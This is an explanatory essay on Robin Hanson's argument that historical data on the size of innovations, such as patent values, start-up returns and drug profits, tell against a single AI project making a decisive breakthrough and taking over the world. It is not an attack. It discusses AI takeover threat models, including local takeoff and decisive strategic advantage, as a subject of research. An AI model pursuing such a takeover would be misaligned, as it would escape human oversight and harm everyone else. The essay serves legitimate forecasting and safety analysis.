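# Historical size distribution of innovations as evidence against a decisive AI breakthrough

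## The argument from past innovations and the measures it uses

The size distribution of innovations describes how much each invention, discovery or improvement in a field contributed to its overall progress. Most progress can come from a few large steps or from many small ones. Economists have studied this question using patent prices, returns on start-ups, citation counts and the engineering histories of single industries. Since 2008 it has also been part of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think that one AI project could make a discovery large enough to put it far ahead of all its rivals, and perhaps to let it take control of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, replies that discoveries of that size almost never happen and that he has seen no good evidence that AI is an exception.

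The dispute is over how "lumpy" progress is, Hanson's word for the degree to which it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. He doubts there will be a local takeoff, in which one AI system or team grows quickly from small beginnings to outweigh the rest of the world. Both sides also call this "foom". He does expect AI to bring fast change. In a March 2023 blog post, *AI Risk Again*, he projected from past trends that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may start to double every few months at some point in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. He expects that growth to happen in many places at once.

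His argument has four steps:

1. In most fields, most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations.
2. AI research is such a field.
3. A team gets far ahead of all the others only by finding an unusually large innovation.
4. So a local takeoff is unlikely.

This argument uses a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases that one accepts as comparable.

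### Origin in the 2008 debate

The argument took shape in November 2008, when Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) later collected the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company keeps its best improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

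Hanson then offered a real case of a team with a head start on a powerful, self-reinforcing technology. Douglas Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team to do that. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Its head start did not let it overtake the world, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools take a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights", which one team cannot supply alone because they usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

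The evidence from Engelbart is a single failure, and his tools did not design their successors without people. Yudkowsky asked in reply what set Engelbart apart from the two things he thought had taken over the world, the first self-copying molecule and the human brain. He said he did not mean farming or industry. He and Hanson were already disagreeing about the reference class, which Hanson drew from economic history and Yudkowsky from the history of life.

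Hanson also put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%. Hanson based his figure on his general reading of the economics of growth and did not calculate it from any dataset. When the collected debate appeared as a free book, an economist writing at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson but offered no new data. The economist expected superintelligence, if it is possible at all, to arrive in a gradual and decentralised way.

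### The premises in later restatements

The argument rests on the empirical claim that most value comes from small innovations. In a March 2016 post, *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson wrote that large lumps are rare, that most innovation comes out of detailed practice, and that abstract theory contributes only a small fraction. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on how AI may develop, he explained that a big idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works, and that the search for those spreads its effect over time. He mentioned a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, which he remembered as fairly smooth, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total rise. Because he was speaking from memory, this example illustrates the claim but does little to establish it. In Quillette's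 *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he made the same point about whole eras, writing that even in the industrial revolution and the computer age, "fast" has not meant "lumpy".

The claim that AI research resembles other fields is harder to support. Hanson approached it in 2016 by comparing firms with nations. One product can gain a great deal from one innovation, because a small team controls it and can keep its work secret. A nation combines the work of many teams, so single innovations matter much less and nations grow more steadily than firms. Hanson thought human-level AI was more like a nation, because a system competent at almost every mental task in an economy would need a nation's range of abilities, whereas a program that plays the board game Go has the narrow range of an ordinary software product. He could therefore tell AI Impacts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best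 human Go players, was a lump and still expect broad AI to advance smoothly.

The averaging works only while innovations stay narrow. If a system's ability is the average of 100 separate skills, an invention that doubles one skill raises the average by 1%, while one that doubles all 100, by improving how the system learns anything, raises it by 100%. Hanson recognized this in *How Different AGI Software*, where he identified his opponents' key claim as being that a small, secretive team could produce innovations far more general than software has seen before, perhaps by relying more on mathematics and basic theory. He said he did not see such innovations, and he invited his opponents to build a dataset of software projects that would show them.

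Hanson's most recent treatment, *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, returns to the question of whether intelligence consists of a few powerful ways of learning or a large collection of particular skills. He wrote it after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that the pace of improvement at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled. In the first case, progress in mathematics and programming would carry over to everything else, while in the second, developers would have to work through the economy topic by topic. Hanson thinks the second is more likely. He also lists other possible explanations for the reported jump, including a one-off gain and tests that no longer distinguish between strong systems. Counts of past patents cannot settle whether he is right about intelligence, because that depends on how minds work.

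Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which is mainly about computer emulations of human brains, contains the densest version of the case. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprinted the passage and called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a local explosion. Hanson gives fifteen reasons, several of which concern the size of innovations. He wrote that in sixty years of AI research, a system's high-level design had mattered only modestly for its performance, new designs were becoming rare, improvements in algorithms seemed to follow improvements in hardware, and neither basic research nor a handful of geniuses accounted for most progress. Other reasons concern brains, such as the claim that human and primate brains differ only modestly. A reader objected that the works Hanson cites support these assertions less strongly than his wording suggests,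 and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson also made the claims about AI design a year before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design today's language models use.

The step from innovations to leads is the least secure of the four. In a 2018 post, which the wiki entry *Lumpiness* quotes, Hanson wrote that a single large discovery could put the AI team that made it far ahead of its rivals. His argument also requires that a team can get far ahead only through a large innovation, but in 2008 he had listed many other causes. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint that list of fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Factors that widen the lead include "lumpy design" (where quality depends on a few crucial choices), unequal resources, earlier wins that make later wins easier, a valuable resource that is easy to seize first, and users who prefer whatever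 product other users have. Leaks of information, shared standards and antitrust law narrow it.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added more, including the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which is the core of his argument from self-improvement. So in 2008 the two men agreed that a team could get far ahead without any one great discovery. The argument from past innovations must then rest on a weaker premise, that a very large innovation is the most plausible way to gain an overwhelming lead. Its conclusion is also weaker, because the rarity of large innovations makes a local takeoff unlikely only if the other routes are unlikely too.

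Hanson's separate argument about competition partly fills this gap. In 2014, replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he asked what would let one small project improve software faster than the entire rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. Feedback that helps everyone equally gives nobody a lead. In *AI Risk Again* he added that the venture would have to stop others from using its key innovation throughout the explosive growth. By 2023 he put the full scenario at much less than 1%, since it requires a very large advance, a very broad one and a long-kept secret, each of which is rare. Three rare features are very unlikely to occur together only if they are fairly independent, and a method for improving AI could well be both a large and a broad advance for the same reason.

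AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, learned Go without any human games and surpassed its predecessors. Yudkowsky presented it as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson answered in 2018 that one huge earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. His point holds for earthquakes because their records are long, but someone who does not yet know how common large advances are in AI learns more from one than Hanson allowed.

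Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. In the conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson used two centuries as an illustrative average wait for human-level AI. If human-level AI depended on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance would be about half a percent every year, including next year. If it depended on many small steps, the wait would be close to the average, perhaps 10% more or less. When progress takes k equal and independent steps, each equally likely to be completed at any moment, the standard deviation of the total wait is the average divided by the square root of k. For a 200-year average, 100 steps give a standard deviation of 20 years, which matches Hanson's 10%, compared with 200 years for a single step.

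### The exceptions Hanson grants

Hanson accepts that some innovations are very large. In 2018 he named nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as cases where particular big innovations accounted for much of the value. In *AI Risk Again* he also allowed that the human, farming and industrial revolutions were each likely the result of a single underlying innovation. He gave two reasons why this does not support the case for a local takeoff. First, these were the three biggest innovations in human history, so the base rate is very low. Second, large parts of the relevant world grew together each time, whereas in a local takeoff one tiny part would overwhelm all the rest.

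The reply is persuasive for farming and industry, which spread across peoples and countries. In a 2008 post included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson attributed that spread mainly to information becoming leakier, in part because competitors shared more standards. The reply is less persuasive for humans. The new abilities may have spread widely among human groups, but among primates one lineage displaced the others, as Hanson has written. The human case therefore supports him if "the relevant world" means humans, but counts against him if it means primates. In the same 2008 post, he noted that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. His explanation about leakier information suggests examining how easily rivals can copy later innovations, as well as how large those innovations are.

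### Lumpy innovations and lumpy services

In this debate, "lumpy" can describe tasks as well as innovations. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI will probably take the form of many separate services, such as translating, planning or testing software, often from different suppliers. Each service would have a narrow task, and learning new skills would be a separate service from using them. In a 2019 post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson welcomed the report as a related argument but distinguished the lumpiness of tasks, which it discussed, from the lumpiness of innovation, his own subject.

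A service is lumpy when it covers a wide range of tasks and would be much less efficient if broken up. Drexler's critics expect AI to be lumpy. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Rohin Shah, who expected a unified agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks because systems trained as one piece have tended to beat systems assembled from parts. Peter McCluskey gave the example of curing cancer, where having people check every subtask would delay the cure, perhaps by hours and perhaps by months. Hanson compared these worries to the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. He wrote that economists have long studied when a firm does better to make something itself than to buy it, and that most do not expect unregulated firms to become huge.

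Neither kind of lumpiness implies the other. A computer operating system does a wide range of things, but programmers build it from many small improvements, so it is a lumpy service without a lumpy innovation. A single mathematical discovery might speed up thousands of narrow programs, each from a different seller, which would make it a lumpy innovation without a lumpy service. A general-purpose language model is a lumpy service whether the ideas behind it were large or small. If several companies offer models of about equal ability, none of them has the lead that a local takeoff requires.

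### Value, jumps and leads

Within the argument about innovation itself, three quantities call for separate measurement.

The distribution of value across innovations is skewed when a few are worth far more than the typical one. *Concentration of value* is the share of a field's total value that comes from those few. Data on patents, start-ups and citations provide evidence on concentration.

*Jump in a trend* describes how far one advance departs from a technology's earlier course. A discontinuity is such a jump, measured by how many years early it came, given the previous rate of progress. If a machine's speed has risen 10% a year and a new model doubles it overnight, the discontinuity is about seven years. If the speed had risen 1% a year, the same doubling would be a discontinuity of about seventy years. The size of a discontinuity therefore depends on both the invention and the field's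 previous rate of progress.

*Lead over rivals* is the time by which one team is ahead of its nearest rival. A lead is decisive if it is large and lasting enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. Only lead over rivals bears directly on a local takeoff.

Each of the three measures can be large while the other two are small. Suppose one of a thousand inventions is a cheap lens coating that accounts for a third of their total value because every phone, camera and pair of glasses uses it. Lens quality improves by its usual few percent that year, so there is no jump. The inventor licenses the coating to every manufacturer on the day of the patent, so no one gains a lead.

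A jump ahead of a trend can add little value. Suppose a government pays for a bridge with a span fifty years ahead of the trend. Five firms could have built it with methods they already knew, and few people cross it. The bridge stands out on a chart of the longest bridges but adds almost nothing to the value of engineering as a whole.

A company's lead can grow without a large innovation or a break from the technology's past trend. For example, a company might improve its product through hundreds of small steps, none worth more than 1% of the total improvement, while the technology follows that trend exactly. If its competitors run out of money, the company could be four years ahead of the nearest one five years later.

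Hanson infers the size of jumps from the concentration of value, and leads from the size of jumps. Each inference requires an assumption. The first assumes that an innovation delivers most of its value at once and in the performance that people are tracking. This assumption can fail when people perfect a big idea slowly, as the locomotives suggest. Small innovations can also produce a large jump when progress depends on reaching a threshold. *Lumpiness* describes a case in which developers need many small insights, most of which have no visible effect until the last one suddenly makes the system much better. Early work on the atomic bomb followed this pattern. Many advances each added nothing to explosive yield, because there was no working weapon yet, but together they raised it from zero to about twenty kilotons.

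The lead a jump provides depends on how quickly others can copy it. A jump worth seven years of progress gives a lead of only three months if rivals can reproduce it in three months. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that a discontinuity lends itself to one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability in all areas.) The company with bankrupt competitors shows that a long lead can build up without a jump, but not whether that lead could become decisive.

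### How uneven is "lumpy"?

*Lumpiness* also objects that Hanson does not say how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy. Two standard distributions make the question precise.

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply. The value of an invention might depend on how well it works, how many people want it, how soon it arrives and how good the alternatives are, and an invention that does well on every factor is worth far more than one that does well on half of them. The standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ (sigma), determines how unequal the values are. At σ = 2.46, an innovation one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale is worth about 12 times as much as the median innovation, and an innovation two standard deviations above is worth about 137 times as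 much.

In a Pareto distribution, the share of items larger than V falls as V to the power of minus α (alpha). The exponent α is called the tail index. The lower it is, the more slowly very large items become rare and the more the largest items dominate. Doubling V cuts the share of items above it to an eighth when α = 3, but only to half when α = 1. At α = 1, items worth 1 to 2 million dollars have the same total value as those worth 2 to 4 million, or 4 to 8 million, and so on without end, so the mean is infinite. When α is below 1, each bracket has a higher total value than the one before it.

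Both distributions have a short formula for the share of total value that the top fraction p of innovations holds. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1 it is

p^(1 − 1/α).

The derivation takes one line. The smallest item in the top fraction p is p^(−1/α) times the smallest item of all, the average of the top group exceeds the overall average by the same factor, and multiplying that factor by p gives the share. For a tail index of about 1.16 the formula yields the familiar rule that the top 20% hold 80%. For a lognormal distribution the share is

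Φ(σ − z),

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the top fraction p, and Φ (phi) is the proportion of the curve that lies below a given point. Weighting each innovation by its value leaves the bell curve of the logarithms with the same shape and moves it σ standard deviations to the right, which is where the σ comes from.

Now take 1,000 innovations. The table applies the formulas to the top 100, the top 10 and the single largest.

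| Distribution | Top 100 hold | Top 10 hold | Largest one holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.46 | 88% | 55% | 26% |

The formulas describe a very large population, so a sample of exactly 1,000 will differ. The difference is small at α = 3 but matters for the lognormal, where a few rare, very large innovations raise the population figure but are missing from most samples of 1,000. In a typical lognormal sample, the largest innovation holds about 15% of the total.

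The Pareto formula fails when α is 1 or less, because there is no finite mean to divide by. For α below 1, however, the ratio of the total to the largest item averages at most 1/(1 − α), regardless of the number of items. At α = 0.7 that limit is 3.3, so the largest innovation accounts for at least 30% of the total on average. The average ratio for 1,000 innovations is 3.2, and adding another million would barely change it, because the additions would include very large innovations as well as small ones.

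The premise about small innovations can mean either that most value comes from ordinary small improvements or that no single innovation holds most of the value. Under the lognormal, the first claim is false, because the lower 900 innovations together hold only 12% of the value, but the second is true. Hanson's argument depends more on the second. He could accept a very skewed distribution and still deny that one discovery is likely to equal all the others combined, though this would be harder to deny at α = 0.7.

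Converting the example into time shows how large a lead one innovation could give. Suppose that the 1,000 innovations are ten years of a field's output and that value is proportional to progress. The largest innovation is then worth about five weeks of the whole field's work at α = 3, about a year and a half in a typical sample from the lognormal, and three years or more on average at α = 0.7. A team that found it and kept it secret would start with a lead of that size, and would keep the lead until its rivals found the same innovation or another way to achieve the same result.

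## How the money value of inventions is distributed

In the table above, the lognormal distribution with σ = 2.46 gives the top tenth of innovations 88% of the total value. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, found the same share in a real group of inventions, 772 German patents for which they obtained values. In each of the seven other sets of data they examined on the rewards from new technology, the top tenth took about half of the money or more.

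### Eight sets of data

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time. Owners rarely sell patents on an open market, so there is no list of prices. Scherer and colleagues used surveys and interviews to value inventions whose owners had applied for German patents in 1977. They included only patents that owners had renewed until they expired in 1995, which cost a total of 16,075 marks in fees per patent. Of these inventions, 772 came from Germany and 222 from the United States.

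For university inventions, value meant the royalties that companies paid for licences. One set of data covers Harvard's royalties between 1977 and 1995, and another covers those of six research universities in each year from 1991 to 1994. Two more sets record what American venture capital firms gained or lost on 1,053 investments in start-ups between 1969 and 1988. Another, compiled for the study itself, tracks the share prices of 110 high-technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. The last set consists of earlier estimates by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon of the profits from new drugs sold in the United States.

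The table gives the share of each set's value that comes from the top tenth of inventions, and the tail index α that best fits the most valuable ones. The fit uses roughly the top quarter of most sets, but only the top tenth of the German patents.

| Data set | Number of cases | Top tenth's share | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US inventions with German patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
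| Harvard licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities, yearly royalties | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
| Companies after a public offering | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Value is distributed most unevenly among patents, perhaps because each one covers so little. A drug often has several patents behind it, and a company may sell many products, so good and bad luck partly average out. Hanson's comparison of firms with nations relies on the same averaging. The effect is modest here, since the top tenth of start-ups still accounted for around 60% of the value.

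The figures are rough. Scherer and colleagues knew only that the most valuable American inventions were worth more than a certain amount, so they tried averages of $200 million and $250 million for them. The drug estimates assume the same profit margin on every drug. If the best-selling drugs had higher margins, which the authors thought plausible, profits were more concentrated than the table shows. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall pattern. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded that governments should not judge a research programme by its many economic failures, because a few big successes matter far more.

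### Lognormal or Pareto

Most of the tail indices in the table are below 1, and a Pareto distribution with an index that low has an infinite mean. Scherer and colleagues nevertheless judged that a lognormal distribution, whose mean is always finite, fits the data better. Their reason is visible on a chart of the number of inventions worth at least V against V, with both axes logarithmic. A Pareto distribution appears as a straight line falling with a slope of α, while a lognormal distribution appears as a curve that gets steeper as V increases.

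The real data follow a curve, with a steeper slope among the most valuable inventions. For the German patents, the best-fitting slope is 0.42 over all 772 cases but 0.87 over the most valuable 81. For the drugs of the 1970s, the slope rises from 0.43 to 1.22. The data for the two sets of start-ups curve much less. In the Horsley Keogh set, the slope rises only from 0.77 to 0.90.

Because of the bend, a measured tail index can also fall below 1 even when the mean is finite. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 2.46, the slope is about 0.5 at the threshold for the top quarter, 0.7 at the threshold for the top tenth and 1.1 at the threshold for the top hundredth. Someone who measured the slope over the top tenth could get a number close to the German figure of 0.87 and wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite.

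In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997) compared more formally how well the lognormal, Pareto and Singh-Maddala distributions fit owners' estimates of the value of their full-term German patents. The Singh-Maddala is a more flexible curve that economists also use for incomes. The lognormal appeared to fit best. In *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, Scherer (1996) had already found that university royalties, drug profits and start-up returns were closer to lognormal than to Pareto.

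The evidence for the lognormal is weaker at the very top of the distribution. Scherer and colleagues noted that the most valuable cases in many of their data sets lay close to a straight line. One of the German patents was worth about a billion marks, far more than any other, and the Harvard royalties and drug profits had similar outliers. A good fit over hundreds of ordinary patents is weak evidence that the lognormal also fits these few.

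A bend can also appear when the underlying distribution is Pareto. In a simulation, the same authors drew values from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5 and then let each patent raise or lower the value of its neighbours, as patents on related inventions do. The line bent because a very valuable patent could greatly change a small neighbour's value but was hardly affected in return. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen later applied statistical methods designed for extreme values, mainly to patent citations.

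Whether investors can reduce risk by backing many projects depends on which of the two curves is correct. As they back more projects, the average return settles slowly under a lognormal distribution but never settles under a Pareto distribution with α below 1. Scherer and colleagues missed Microsoft in their first search for public offerings. Adding it to the other 110 companies raises the average final value of a $1,000 investment by 23%, from about $4,860 to $5,990.

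The choice of distribution matters to the argument about AI because it affects how often to expect an innovation much larger than any in the sample. Consider the top 1% of German patents. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 0.87, about one in 55 of them would be worth at least 100 times as much as the least valuable of the group. Under the lognormal distribution with σ = 2.46, about one in 740 would be. The two curves can look alike over most of the data, but these frequencies differ thirteenfold, and the gap widens for larger multiples.

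### Renewal fees, share prices and a wider survey

Owners may misjudge or exaggerate the value of their patents, so it helps to look at what they do as well. In many countries, an owner must pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force. An owner who pays $100 presumably thinks that another year of protection, together with the option to renew again, is worth at least $100. Because the fees rise as a patent ages, the share of owners who stop paying each year shows how many patents are worth more than each successive fee.

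*Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries* (Schankerman and Pakes, 1985) applied this method to almost all patents taken out in Britain, France and Germany after 1950. In Britain and France, owners had dropped more than half of their patents by the eighth year, although the fees were still modest. For German patents applied for in 1970 that lasted at least five years, the estimated median value from that point on was $5,710 in 1980 dollars. The mean was $19,124, and one patent in a hundred was worth more than $208,000. A lognormal distribution of initial returns fitted the renewals better than a Pareto or Weibull distribution.

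*Patents as Options* (Pakes 1984) allows for owners who renew a patent because they hope to find a use for it. Pakes estimates that the top tenth of patents hold about 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. The German figure is much lower than the 88% from the survey, even though the survey excluded patents that owners had dropped.

The method cannot measure the most valuable patents. The highest fee is small, so the owners of a $100,000 patent and a $100 million patent would both pay it until the patent expires. Schankerman and Pakes acknowledged that they filled in the values of such patents by extending the lognormal curve. The most valuable German patent in Pakes's simulation was worth about $419,000. A billion marks was roughly $550 million at the 1980 exchange rate, or about 1,300 times as much.

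Part of this gap arises because the two methods measure different things. Pakes and Simpson (1989), in *Patent Renewal Data*, distinguished the value of a patent's legal protection from the value of the idea behind it. The protection adds little if a company could have profited from the idea by keeping it secret. The survey by Harhoff and colleagues came closer to measuring the value of the idea, which matters more for judging how uneven innovation is.

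Pakes and Simpson also compared patents in Norway and Finland and found clear differences in value between industries. Accounting for industry removed most of the apparent differences between owners of different nationalities. A base rate drawn from all industries may therefore be wrong for software or any other single field.

In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2012) inferred the value of patents issued to American firms between 1926 and 2010 from how the stock market responded to news about them. The patents they valued more highly also tended to receive more citations later, so the method captures something about the inventions themselves. It doesn't rely on owners' opinions or renewal fees, and it doesn't have the ceiling that limits the renewal studies. However, share prices respond to what investors expect a patent to earn,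 and only to the part they had not already foreseen. A large company's share price also moves every day for reasons unrelated to its patents, so the estimated values of individual patents are uncertain.

A survey across Europe gives results close to those from Germany. *The Value of European Patents*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, estimated a mean value of more than 3 million euros, a median of about a tenth of that, and a most common value of only a few thousand euros. These figures are consistent with a lognormal distribution. In such a distribution, if the mean is 10 times the median, the median is 100 times the most common value, so a median of about 300,000 euros implies a most common value of about 3,000 euros. The matching σ is about 2.15, which would give the top tenth of patents about 81% of the total value.

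### The value of small inventions

Hanson's first premise, that most value comes from many small innovations, is false within a group of patents. In Pakes's estimates for France, the less valuable half of all patents accounted for under 2% of the total value. Even among drugs, the group that fits the premise best, the most valuable tenth accounted for about half of the total.

The evidence better supports the weaker version of the premise, that no single innovation holds most of the value. If someone had invested $1,000 in each of the 110 companies that Scherer and colleagues followed, the stake in the software company Adobe would have made up about 15% of the final total. If Microsoft were added to the group, its stake would have made up about 20%. These are very large shares for one company in more than a hundred, but they are well below half.

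The stronger version could still be true of innovation as a whole, because patents are a selected sample. A worker who finds a slightly better way to set up a machine seldom applies for a patent. If such unpatented improvements were each small but together worth as much as all patents, the top tenth of patents would hold 44% of the combined value instead of 88%.

Some evidence suggests that patents cover only part of the value of inventions. Schankerman and Pakes found that the value of patent protection from the fifth year onwards was about 6% or 7% of what businesses spent on research and development (R&D) in the same year. They concluded that most of the return on R&D does not depend on getting patents. This evidence is indirect, because large innovations can also make money without a patent.

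An invention's value is also hard to separate from that of the improvements around it. If an owner values a patent at 50 million marks, that figure may depend on years of small changes to the product and the factory, the kind of small matching ideas that Hanson described. The surveys count the whole sum as the patent's value, so they could find a very skewed distribution even if small improvements produced much of that value. They cannot show how much the improvements contributed, because they did not value them separately.

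### Market luck as an explanation

Rewards may also be more uneven than the inventions that earned them. Suppose a company's value rises or falls by a random percentage each month. These changes compound, so the values of many such companies approach a lognormal distribution. Economists call this a Gibrat process, after Robert Gibrat, who proposed it in 1931.

Scherer and colleagues tested this explanation on their 110 public offerings. By the end of 1995, 52 of the companies had survived, 23 had merged with others and 35 had lost their stock market listings. $1,000 invested in each would have grown to $534,580 in total, only slightly more than the $501,908 from the same money invested in the NASDAQ index of American shares. But results differed enormously between companies, and the differences grew with time. Among the 13 most valuable survivors, including Microsoft, the tail index fell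 from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995.

The monthly changes looked much like a random walk, in which each step is independent of earlier ones. Once the authors allowed for market-wide movements, successive changes in a company's share price were mostly unrelated. Only four of 53 companies had a statistically clear upward drift: Microsoft, Adobe, Compaq and Concord Computing. The authors thought Microsoft had almost certainly benefited from more than chance, because IBM's early choice of its operating system tied later users to it.

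They then simulated 100 imaginary companies with identical prospects. Each grew by an average of 1.03% a month, with random variation that had a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points, about the same as for the real companies. The top tenth held 31% of the value after two years, 49% after four and 67% after ten. Among the real companies, the top tenth held 62% in 1995. Inequality grows in the simulation because the standard deviation of the logarithm of company value increases with the square root of time. After 120 months it is about 0.186 × √120, or 2.0.

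Chance alone can therefore produce about as much inequality as these companies had. It can also produce what looks like lasting success. Three of the four most valuable imaginary companies after ten years were already among the top 13 after four years, although none had any advantage beyond its earlier luck.

This result does not establish that the real differences were due to luck. The monthly changes could have come from fashion and accident, or from investors slowly discovering which inventions were good. Share prices respond to news, which is unpredictable by definition, so if one company had a much better technology from the start and investors learned this gradually, its share price could still follow something close to a random walk. Scherer and colleagues themselves described the simple Gibrat process as a "black box" because it does not identify the events behind each change.

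Some of those events are discoveries by the inventors. Pakes estimated that just under a fifth of French patent owners found a more profitable use for their invention in the first year, and that this learning had practically ended by the fifth year. The distribution became much more skewed during that time. Finding a use for an invention is itself a kind of innovation, so it is not luck in the way that a change in fashion is.

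Scherer and colleagues tried to find the source of the inequality with a model based on the success rates of real R&D projects. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues had collected the rates from 16 corporations in the chemical, drug, electronics and oil industries. On average, 57% of projects met their technical goals. Companies brought 65% of those to market, and 74% of those products earned an adequate return. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 27%.

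In a simulation, 156 imaginary firms had success rates that varied randomly around these averages. Each firm's three rates were multiplied together and then by a possible profit that was the same for every firm. The top tenth of firms earned only 23.8% of the profits. That is almost exactly half the top tenth's share in the data on early-1980s drugs, and less than half its share in all the other real data. Ordinary differences in the chance of success therefore explain little of the inequality if every project has the same possible profit. Mansfield's projects came mostly from large, established companies, so the risks facing start-ups may have been greater.

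A more detailed model let the possible profits vary between innovations. Each of 20 runs simulated about 120 innovations, with competing firms that entered the market at different times, gained an advantage by being early and eventually lost business to newer products. When the possible profits were spread evenly between $100 and $1,000 a year, the top tenth of first entrants took between 23% and 27% of the total. When they were as uneven as the sizes of American manufacturing industries, the top tenth took between 26% and 55%. Adding random yearly changes in market share did not increase the concentration and, if anything, reduced it. No run produced a distribution as uneven as that of the real patents.

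Market luck is thus enough to explain the share prices but not the patents. The detailed model gives more weight to the size of the opportunity, which often means the size of the market. Schankerman and Pakes found a similar pattern across countries. The average value of a patent application was $4,735 in Britain, $4,792 in France and $6,502 in Germany, almost exactly in proportion to the sizes of the three economies. German patents were probably worth more because they covered more customers, not because they contained bigger technical advances.

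This weakens the earlier conversion of a top innovation into a year and a half of a field's work, which assumed that value is proportional to progress. If two equally difficult improvements apply to markets of very different sizes, one may be worth a hundred times as much as the other without advancing its field any further. Money value is therefore probably more skewed than technical progress, but none of these studies measured how much more.

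### One invention and the whole economy

An invention can dominate its group and still be tiny compared with the economy. The most valuable patent in the German survey, the billion-mark patent, was worth about $550 million. In a comparison with patents applied for in 1970, Schankerman and Pakes put Germany's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, at $623.8 billion. (Their text prints "million", evidently a misprint.) The patent was worth less than a thousandth of that.

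Even that comparison overstates the patent's importance, because owners earn its value over many years. Spread over an 18-year life, the value comes to about $30 million a year, or roughly one part in 20,000 of GDP. An economy of that size growing by 3% a year would add as much to its yearly output in about 14 hours.

The owner's profit excludes the benefits to customers and to other companies that learned from the invention, which can be much larger. But even if society gained 50 times as much as the owner, the invention would have added only about a quarter of one percent to yearly output. On this evidence, Hanson is right that even an exceptional invention adds very little to a modern economy's output, and the skew in patent values does not contradict him.

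The sample, however, contains only 772 patents from a single year, each on a specific device, substance or process. Farming, writing and the scientific method would not appear in such a sample, and the dispute about AI is over whether a general-purpose method on that scale might be found. Estimating how often inventions of that size occur would require extending the curve far beyond the data.

How often a decisive invention should be expected depends heavily on which of the two distributions is used. If such an invention had to be worth a tenth of German output every year, it would be worth about 2,000 times as much as the billion-mark patent. If that patent is taken as the most valuable of 772, extending a Pareto distribution with α = 0.87 from there implies that about one full-term patent in 575,000 would be valuable enough. A lognormal distribution with σ = 2.46 implies about one in two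 billion. In a country where 2,000 patents a year last the full term, the average wait would be about three centuries with the Pareto distribution and about a million years with the lognormal.

Neither figure is a forecast, since nobody has checked either curve for inventions this valuable. Both still imply that such an invention is very rare, and a tenth of one country's output is far less than a team would need to outweigh the rest of the world. The patent data therefore support a low base rate for overwhelming inventions, but that rate is uncertain by a factor of several thousand.

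## What citations to papers and patents show

A patent's monetary value depends on the size of its market as well as on the technical advance behind it, while citations depend less on markets. Researchers who publish a paper or apply for a patent cite earlier work that theirs builds on or resembles, so a work's citation count roughly measures how widely others have used it. Hanson thinks these counts could show whether AI research is lumpier than other research. In a 2018 post, he called the lumpiness of citations "remarkably constant across research fields" and used that regularity to propose a test that could change his mind about AI.

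### A common curve for most fields

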